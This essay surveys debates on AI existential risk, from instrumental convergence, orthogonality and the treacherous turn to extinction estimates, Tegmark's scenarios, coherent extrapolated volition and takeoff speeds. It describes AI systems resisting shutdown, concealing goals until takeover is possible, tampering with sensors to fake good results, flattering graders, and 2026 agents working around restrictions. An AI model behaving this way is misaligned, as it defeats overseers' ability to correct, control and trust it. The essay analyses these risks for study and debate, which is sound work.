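The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first premise true by definition. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he defined an intelligent system as anything that pursues a goal by choosing the actions most likely to achieve it. Bensinger and colleagues give a more practical reason. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, which run into obstacles nobody foresaw. To finish such a project, a system must keep finding new ways to reach the same result. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a small scale, changing its plans whenever an opponent blocks them while still playing to win.

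Grace replied that "goal-directed" can mean several things, and that only an extreme version is dangerous. Economists describe an ideal agent that ranks all possible outcomes on one scale and always takes the action with the best expected result. Such an agent has some reason to control anything that affects the outcome, which may include everything. But a machine can reliably produce a result without behaving like this. Grace imagined a household robot that keeps the house tidy by following a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It never looks for a new way to tidy and has no tendency to improve itself. She expected many buyers to prefer limited systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unpredictable ways.

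Omohundro argued that a limited system would not stay limited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system able to rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would eventually become the economists' ideal agent. Grace doubted that the repairs would always help. Suppose a system ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears and pears above apples. If it tries to fix this by moving oranges down to the level of pears, its preferences will still be circular.

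Jenner and Treutlein ask how hard the task is, setting aside the question of ideal agents. Fixed rules may be enough to drive a car across town. But if a task is beyond all of humanity now, any system that reliably accomplishes it must find approaches nobody has thought of, and many of those involve gathering resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. For example, an election is much harder to win when the opponent has an equally good AI.

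This seems the better argument, and developments since have tended to support it. Grace wrote that if she was right, demand would be mostly for systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Instead, the leading companies now build agents and give them research tasks that last for hours or days. These agents remain far from ideal maximisers, so her distinction still matters.

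### Why intelligence would not supply good goals

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and it contradicts many people's expectation that a very intelligent being would also be wise. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be extremely good at all three and use them only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

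Bostrom gave two answers to the obvious objection that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them. The first came from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. The second was that even if Hume was wrong, and moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

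The thesis establishes only that a brilliant system with terrible goals is possible. Whether anyone is likely to build one depends on how AI gets its goals, and that part of the argument has changed since 2003. In Bostrom's version, programmers wrote a goal and got it wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they also co-wrote *The Problem* with Bensinger and colleagues, independently of the book. In this newer version, nobody writes the goal. Developers "grow" a neural network by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, and they cannot inspect it to learn what it will pursue in new circumstances.

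Bensinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing and produced, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. They distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system. They consider inner alignment more fundamental, and think developers could not reliably build a paperclip maximiser even if they wanted one.

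Grace thought that training might nevertheless get close enough. People's values differ too, and most of us do not regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If an AI's values left out boredom, for example, the best possible future by those values might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answered that a face without a nose is also badly wrong, yet image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, a mistake people make when they draw from memory. She thought a system that learned values from many examples would make smaller errors.

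Whether small errors are safe depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a person would score every possible future from 0 to 100, and the AI's scores are always within 1 point of the person's. The future the AI ranks highest is then at most 2 points worse, by the person's scoring, than the best one available. But suppose the scores agree in every ordinary case, and the AI gives 100 to one unusual future that the person would score 0, in which the AI has tampered with all the cameras and sensors so that everything merely looks fine. A system that searches for the highest score will find and choose that future.

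Jenner and Treutlein expect errors of this second kind because people reward what looks good to them. They also point out that an image generator only has to produce faces like those it has seen. If a program instead searches for the picture that a face detector scores highest, the result does not look like a face. Grace's comparison therefore works well for an AI that imitates people and much less well for one that searches for results no person has achieved.

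### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

The best-known version of the next step is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. His example in the talk was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. Extra computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. He compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, although adults in his audiences had stood up and screamed at him.

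The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. If a book-loving system lets an arsonist change its goal to burning books, it will work against everything it now values. In some cases, though, a system might choose to change its goals, for instance by adopting a taste for revenge and revealing it to deter attacks. Omohundro defined his "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he thought careful design could remove them.

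Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as "instrumental convergence". He listed five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because people do some useful things, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do them. Even a modest goal might lead an AI to acquire resources without limit. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use all available resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. This assumes that the AI gives up nothing it values by checking, and Bostrom noted that an AI with equally powerful competitors might behave differently.

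Sienicki and Sienicki put the point about survival as an inequality. Let *V* be the result a system can expect, measured by its own goal. The goal favours staying in operation only if

*V*(continue) > *V*(accept shutdown)

Being switched off need not stop a system from achieving its goal. The task may be finished, another system may be ready to take over, or the goal may itself include stopping when an authorised person says so. Gaining more resources need not help either. A free extra option can never make the best available plan worse, but real resources take time to acquire, and acquiring them may provoke resistance. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that the best strategies in certain mathematical environments tend to keep options open. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this result but note that a trained system may not follow the best strategy, or even recognise it.

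Grace had two related objections. First, a system with short-term goals has little reason to seize power, just as a player who cares only about winning his current timed chess game should not spend the time raising money for a better computer. Second, for most goals, the drawbacks of taking over the world far outweigh the benefits. She gave the example of her own wish for a good romance, which world domination would probably be a poor way to get. Jenner and Treutlein answered the first objection by saying that a goal a few years away is long-term enough to motivate a takeover that needs only one year. The strength of the second depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed, which invented numbers can illustrate.

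Suppose an AI can achieve 90% of its goal by obeying the law. It could achieve the whole goal by seizing control, but if it tried and failed, it would achieve none of it.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Expected result of trying | Expected result of obeying the law | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | Obey |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | Obey |
| 89% | 89% | 90% | Obey |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | Seize control |

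Grace is right about the first three rows. In the last row, the AI has the same goal, but its best choice is the opposite.

### Good behaviour that ends

Bostrom described this reversal at the end of his 2012 paper. An AI whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation produces the most decimals. Once it expects to calculate more by destroying the human species, its behaviour takes a "sinister turn". He later called this the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence*. It can happen without a secret plan, because the AI might cooperate for years without considering betrayal until a change in its circumstances makes betrayal worthwhile.

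A more capable system might also hide its goals deliberately. Bensinger and colleagues think the strategy of behaving well until there is a chance to seize power is obvious enough that even fairly unintelligent people can manage it. They conclude that no test in an artificial setting can establish that a superintelligence is friendly. They compare such a test to trying to find out whether someone would abuse power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching.

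Grace acknowledged this danger. She expected training to produce nearly human values unless it accidentally created a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share them, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. One of the main disagreements is therefore whether training would create such a system. It would need to have a goal beyond its current task, know that people are evaluating it, and consistently conceal the goal. Earlier, less capable systems would probably make mistakes that people could notice if development were slow enough to investigate them.

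### Why people might not survive

Bensinger and colleagues quote an old slogan about an AI's attitude to a person: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." They give three reasons why a misaligned superintelligence would kill people. It could use their air, water, food and sunlight for something else. It might see them as a threat, if only because they could build another superintelligence with different goals. It might kill them as a side effect of construction, if self-copying machines produced enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

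Some economists' reasoning suggests that the AI would do better to trade with people, because under the law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker partner. Critics reply that this argument assumes the stronger side can't take what the weaker side has. People stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. An AI might still leave people alone if it gave up very little by doing so.

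Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs its own argument. A financial collapse, a war or even the end of modern civilisation would leave survivors, since people live all over the world and some depend very little on infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail. The AI's industry could make them fail by making the planet too hot for life, but only if it could grow large enough before anyone stopped it. Permanent disempowerment is easier to bring about because it doesn't require anyone to die.

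The claim that the AI would win rests partly on speed. Bensinger and colleagues imagine an AI at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people, so that each does about two centuries of thinking every week. They admit that experiments would slow it down. Grace objected, much as Ceglowski had, that human power comes mainly from society rather than individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

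Grace's point is a good reason to doubt that the first AI slightly better than a human could take over. It applies less strongly to later AIs, which could run as millions of copies. So Jenner and Treutlein ask whether companies would stop building stronger systems before one became strong enough to take over. But the strength required would also increase, because people would have better defences and other AIs to help them.

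Grace also substituted "corporation" for "AI" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek resources and can do far more than any individual, yet they have not destroyed humanity. Jenner and Treutlein answered that a corporation consists of a limited number of people who coordinate imperfectly, so it has no clear way to become stronger than everyone else. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend heavily on how much better AIs would be than people at working together.

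### Evidence from present models

Yudkowsky and Soares make their conclusion conditional. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon would be "a death sentence" if people used anything like modern methods and their present understanding. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, the book's warning applies to any group anywhere on the planet. A Lawfare review called the central thesis unproven. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that one chapter contained almost no empirical research. All three work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint is fair and deserves a reply.

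Bensinger and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1, which planned further ahead than earlier language models, also pursued its tasks more tenaciously, as one would expect from the first premise. They add that developers train models to give answers that human evaluators rate highly, and that one unwanted result is flattery.

An experiment could test whether a model has learned to please whoever grades it. Researchers would take versions of one model from different stages of training, teach each version that its grader wants one thing and its users another, and see whose wishes it follows. If later versions followed the grader more often, that would support the premise that training can instil goals nobody chose. It would be much weaker evidence that models seek survival or power, since a model can try to please its grader within one task and have no plans beyond it.

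Bensinger and colleagues cite a January 2024 Anthropic experiment on concealment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that its developers would release it. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but not that ordinary training would make it do so. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents also went beyond their instructions, often by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

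Experiments like these can show which tendencies a training method produces, whether more training strengthens them and whether a particular remedy works. They cannot show what a system would do with a real opportunity to take over, because no current model has one. They also cannot show whether a tendency in today's models would persist in a system that had redesigned itself several times.

If bad results count as evidence of danger, good results from today's models should also carry some weight, because good behaviour from a model that is poor at deception is evidence about its goals. That evidence will weaken as models get better at recognising tests. Researchers would depend less on behaviour if they could identify a model's goals from its internal workings, but Bensinger and colleagues say that nobody can yet do this reliably.

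### How likely researchers think extinction is

Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject. Individual researchers have also given their own figures, though in answer to different questions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, and said that he considered current models low-risk. Jan Leike gave a very wide range in August 2023, when he co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence.

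| Who | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Future AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 10% | The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI |
| Leike, 2023 | 10% to 90% | An extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence |
| Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat", with no time limit |
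| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | Over 90% | Extinction, unless governments act aggressively soon |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |

The two survey results show how rough such numbers are. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different groups answered the two questions, but the wording probably also affected the answers.

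Grace concluded in 2022 that the risk was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. In 2023, AI Impacts' *Will malign AI agents control the future?* called the risk substantial but none of the known arguments for it strongly compelling. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability. They separate the chance of a worldwide catastrophe from the chance that people would then fail to recover. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, the risk from that route is 3% for someone who puts the chance of recovery at 90%, and 27% for someone who puts it at 10%.

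If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the argument has about a 33% chance of being right. To reach 90%, each premise would need a probability of about 98%. Few of the replies to Grace justify that much confidence. But AI could also cause extinction in ways the argument leaves out, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, so the total risk could be higher than the argument's chance of being right.

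## 2014 to 2026: futures in which superintelligence helps

Many people who warn about extinction, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, also think a superintelligence with the right goals could do enormous good. Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes twelve scenarios, some in which this happens and some in which it does not. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them, and the table sorts them by what happens to people. "Uploads" are human minds copied onto computers.

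| Outcome | Scenario | What happens | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | AIs go on respecting the property of much weaker beings |
| Helps | Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Its idea of a good life is right |
| Helps | Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier while they still feel in charge | It can do a lot of good without revealing itself |
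| Helps | Gatekeeper | An AI does little except stop anyone from building another superintelligence | It can find every rival project and wants nothing more |
| Helps | Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use its inventions | The confinement holds, and the owners behave well |
| Ignores | Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals | It has a use for people but doesn't care what they want |
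| Eliminates | Conquerors | An AI gets rid of people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | Its goals conflict with human survival, and nobody can stop it |
| Eliminates | Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy children | People accept AIs as their heirs |
| Never built | Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | Nobody has enough reason to build a superintelligence |
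| Never built | 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | A state can watch everyone indefinitely |
| Never built | Reversion | Society gives up modern technology, in the style of the Amish | Nobody starts again |
| Never built | Self-destruction | War or engineered disease kills everyone first | Other dangers arrive sooner |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Innovation Vista's summary of the book counts the zookeeper as a friendly AI, although the people in its care lament their fate. None of the twelve scenarios describes pure neglect, in which an AI pursues its own projects and leaves people alone.

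### Who would hold power

The benevolent dictator makes the rules and enforces them. No court, army or opposition party could remove it, which keeps its rule stable but also means that a mistake in its idea of human welfare might never be corrected. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and danger but disregard their liberty. He thought any short list of moral principles would fail in a similar way. If human psychology contains 245 drives and the programmers copy only ten, the AI will disregard the other 235.

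The protector god is just as powerful but hides its power, and many people doubt that it exists. Secrecy limits how much it can help. It might steer a biologist towards the right experiment, but it could not cure every cancer patient overnight without revealing itself, so it would have to let some people die whom it could have saved. Nobody could object to these decisions, because nobody would know about them. If the protector began to care less about people, they might blame the results on bad luck.

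A gatekeeper seems more modest because it intervenes only to prevent a second superintelligence. People govern themselves, with help from robots slightly less intelligent than they are. But to do its job reliably, the gatekeeper would need to know what every large computer was doing and be able to shut any of them down, including military ones. If its goal were slightly wrong, it might treat a clever medical program as a rival. Even a gatekeeper that worked perfectly would hold back technology forever, according to Conn's summary, so people would never get the cures that only a superintelligence could find.

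In the enslaved god scenario, the people who control the AI hold the power. They have to keep it from escaping, which Vinge thought impossible over the long run, and prevent a faction from seizing the controls. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI. Making AI more obedient could increase the danger of human takeover, since a perfectly obedient AI would carry out a would-be dictator's orders that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. The technology blog The Technium says that keeping AIs as slaves would be "toxic" for the masters, even if the AIs did not mind.

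Coexistence under property rights divides power among many owners. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that machines will make more and more corporate decisions until they run the world. It expects this to go well because the machines will follow the rules of capitalism and have reasons to serve people, "at least for a while". They might follow those rules longer if property rights also protected them from one another. But they could protect one another's property without protecting anyone else's, as many human societies have done. People could also lose their share legally. Those without savings would have nothing to sell once machines did all the work, and those with savings would negotiate with far more capable partners.

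Shared ownership would deal with that problem by giving everyone an income. But Tegmark's egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence, and it lasts only until some group becomes ambitious or curious enough to build one. A society that wanted both superintelligence and shared ownership would need someone to enforce the sharing. If an AI enforced it, that AI would have much of the benevolent dictator's power.

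### Four assumptions

A helpful outcome requires, first, that the AI's goals are good for people. According to the argument for extinction, nobody knows how to ensure this. The only exception is the enslaved god scenario, in which the AI could be helpful without such goals for as long as it remained confined.

Second, someone has to decide whose values count. Half of humanity might want an AI to abolish meat farming, and the other half might want it to make meat cheaper. An AI that served one government faithfully could be a disaster for neighbouring countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject the common view that everything depends on alignment and that an aligned superintelligence would solve all the remaining problems. They argue that some of those problems will arise before such a system exists, and that some opportunities to deal with them will close early.

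The third assumption is that the benefits reach people. The same authors think an intelligence explosion could produce enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Suppose the world's output grows a hundredfold and the owners of AI keep 99% of it. Everyone else would then share as much as the world produces today, so even a very unequal split could leave most people better off. But if the owners no longer needed anyone's labour, other people would receive their 1% only through law or generosity.

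Finally, these futures require that no rival AI undoes the result. The dictator, the protector and the gatekeeper can each suppress competitors. A world of many AIs depends on the helpful ones together being stronger than any harmful one. This requirement makes the second assumption harder to satisfy, because the surest protection against rivals is a single dominant AI, and a mistake about whose values it serves could then become permanent.

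### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal was meant to avoid that kind of permanent mistake. He noticed that people who suggested moral principles for AI never seemed to ask what would happen if the principles were wrong. He instead wanted the first superintelligence to work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had matured further together.

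His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but has not helped him. For harder questions, the AI would use a detailed model of each person's mind to predict how that person's wishes would change with learning and reflection. Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong with the prediction:

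- **Spread:** the person might come to want any of several different things.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict one another.
- **Distance:** the person today would find the predicted wish hard to understand or accept.

The AI would act where many people's predicted wishes agreed. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to forbid something than to require it. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand today, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill their lives with them. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that these rules might make the system too hard to change, so he demoted them to suggestions for a later stage.

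The extrapolation was meant only as a starting point. The system could be replaced with a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all if that was what humanity was predicted to want. Until the final launch, the programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

Yudkowsky included everyone because he asked himself what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would tell them to consult the wiser people they might become instead of trusting their present opinions. The terrorists would give him the same advice. They could not persuade him to consult only Muslims, so they would ask him to consult the whole world.

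One early reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that a majority could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky agreed that this could happen. If only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness, the other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He still refused to build in a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He guessed that humanity's predicted wishes would include such a bill anyway.

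That leaves the Last Judge as the main protection against a cruel majority, a nearly impossible job. Yudkowsky was certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today, just as much of modern America would have horrified Americans in 1800, so a horrified judge would have to decide whether the future was evil or merely unfamiliar.

Another criticism is that learning may change people's wishes beyond recognition. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to settle an abstract question about patterns on a grid. If education accounts for the difference between them, the wishes of a fully educated hunter-gatherer may have little to do with the man himself. Yudkowsky's answer was to give less weight to wishes that are further from people's present ones. But an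 AI that stays close to people's present wishes will also preserve more of their mistakes, and the proposal has no clear rule for how close it should stay.

Yudkowsky thought this was the easiest part of the problem to explain. He thought the hard part was making an AI that kept any chosen goal without wiping out humanity.

### Cures and longer lives

The most specific promises concern medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. By powerful AI he meant something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, reports that the predicted achievements include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. According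 to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, Amodei also thought human lifespans might double to 150 years. He pointed out that life expectancy had almost doubled in the twentieth century, though he accepted that slowing ageing would take different methods from those that stopped children dying of disease.

Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up starts with his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concluded that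 with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

He was very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, which would fit a century of progress into one year. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments can take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He compared intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use without enough planes. Clinical trials would also slow progress, but less for drugs that work very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, much faster than usual.

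In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks a superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, for instance by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, people would live for around 1,400 years on average. He also hopes a superintelligence would help prevent wars and defend against new biological weapons.

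### What AI had contributed by late 2026

AI had delivered most in mathematics. Even before the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November, Jack Clark (2026) told an audience of economists and bankers, in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, that AI had helped to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by Paul Erdős. In many cases the AI had supplied the central insight. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the subject, but mathematicians can check the proofs.

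Clark said that researchers in biology had used AI to design viruses from scratch and find new drug candidates, and that drugs designed largely by AI were already in trials. Two years earlier, Amodei had pointed to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProteo, which designs new ones. He thought they proved that AI could solve some important problems in biology much better than people, although each was a narrow tool. But a newly designed protein is still a long way from being a medicine, which also has to be safe and make patients healthier.

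These results fit Amodei's account of what limits progress. A proof needs no cell cultures or patients, so mathematics could speed up first. The results are much weaker evidence that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Amodei wrote in 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. His forecast could still be right, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, and in 2024 he thought 2026 was the earliest likely date for that.

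The results also cannot show whether a superintelligence would choose to help. People selected the problems and kept control of the systems, and a system with quite different goals might have produced the same proofs.

### How much risk the benefits would justify

Bostrom uses his estimate of lifespan to argue that people alive today should accept a considerable risk. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

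His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the promised lifespan. The middle row below applies the same formula to Amodei's figure of 150 years, for a 30-year-old.

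| Average years left if the launch goes well | Risk of universal death at which launching stops adding years |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 120 | 67% |
| 60 | 33% |

The 97% figure is based on averages, and few people would treat it as a rule for their own lives. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, but most people would probably prefer 40 years for certain. Bostrom's more complicated models account for this by giving each extra year less value than the one before. They also include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is then usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

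About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of humanity. Even if a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths from its first day, waiting a year would save more of the people now alive than would die in that year if the wait reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives those lives much weight will tolerate far less risk. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said its calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" but expected people to quote the paper in support of faster development. The reply was that the paper examines one moral perspective in isolation and does not offer an overall verdict. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom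 read Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Comfortable but not free

Even if a superintelligence cured every disease and treated everyone kindly, people might have lost something important. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if humanity was lucky, computers might decide to keep people as pets. Some people find this acceptable, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that he would like to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time.

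Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being a pet is incompatible with freedom, however kind the owner. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, even if he never does so. A horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

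Sparrow argues that people would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. It would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and then do it, since it could stop asking, or for people to know that it would never want to harm anyone. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, and concludes that if research might really lead to one, people have strong reason to stop.

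Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would count against the existence of a perfectly good God, who could also interfere whenever he chose. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject part of the argument. Luck rejects the assumption that people should want complete freedom. He imagines that humanity grows rich and corrupt with the help of a superintelligence and decides to attack alien civilisations to protect its luxuries. If the AI cannot act against human wishes, people destroy or enslave all other conscious life. An AI that can do so stops them, which is the better future even though humanity is less free. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while still being stopped from doing something terrible. He compares the AI's power to the power that good parents have over their children.

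Luck's example makes it hard to argue that domination is always worse than the alternative. It is less helpful in deciding whether to build a particular AI, because people could not take back control if they had misjudged it, and Luck himself is not confident that a real system would deserve such power. The comparison with parents has a similar weakness, because courts can take children away from bad parents, and children eventually grow up. Yudkowsky at least tried to allow for growing up. He hoped his system would give humanity time to mature, and that people's direct votes would gradually replace the AI's predictions of what they would want.

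Sparrow's own remedy could also take away people's freedom. In two of Tegmark's four futures without superintelligence, people avoid it by submitting to a surveillance state or giving up modern technology. A ban that democracies agreed to and could later repeal would be much easier to reconcile with Pettit's idea of freedom, provided governments could enforce it without watching everyone.

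## 2018 to 2022: the case for gradual change

Governments are more likely to agree on a ban or other rules for AI if AI visibly changes the world before anyone builds a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in February 2018 that these changes would come first. He became the leading defender of gradual change, as Robin Hanson had been in the 2008 debate. But he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 account of the dispute.

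### Slightly worse and slightly earlier

Christiano observed that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first. He added that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If both claims are true, then before any AI is overwhelmingly good at research, business or war, many people will have built AIs that are nearly as good, and those AIs will already have changed the world.

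The profit motive strengthens the argument. Christiano reasoned that if a company could raise $100 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the economy, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. An AI that later tried to seize power would then face people equipped with slightly weaker AIs, and would find it much harder to succeed than it would have in the world of 2018.

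Christiano agreed with his opponents that progress would be extremely fast once AI had reached human level, but they disagreed about the years before that. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress, which suddenly breaks with the earlier trend, from progress along a steadily steepening curve, which can become very fast without any break. I. J. Good's argument gives a reason to expect very fast progress above human level. It doesn't imply a break on the way there, since an AI slightly below that level could already speed up research somewhat.

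### A test that "slow" takeoff can pass quickly

Christiano also proposed a test for whether takeoff is slow. The world economy must double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling to end before the first two-year doubling began.

| Time in which the economy doubles | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 3% |
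| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "slow" is therefore misleading. If such a takeoff began when a child was five, the world economy could double by the time the child was nine and double again by ten. Christiano thought it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to get from very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI, and he warned that people could easily waste that time.

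Past economic revolutions were mostly gradual by a general version of the test. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found such cases only before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution was not one of them.

A takeoff can pass the test and still feel sudden. The online discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple calculation in which AI can replace people in any job and AI output triples every year. The table shows the results, with human output fixed at 100.

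| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

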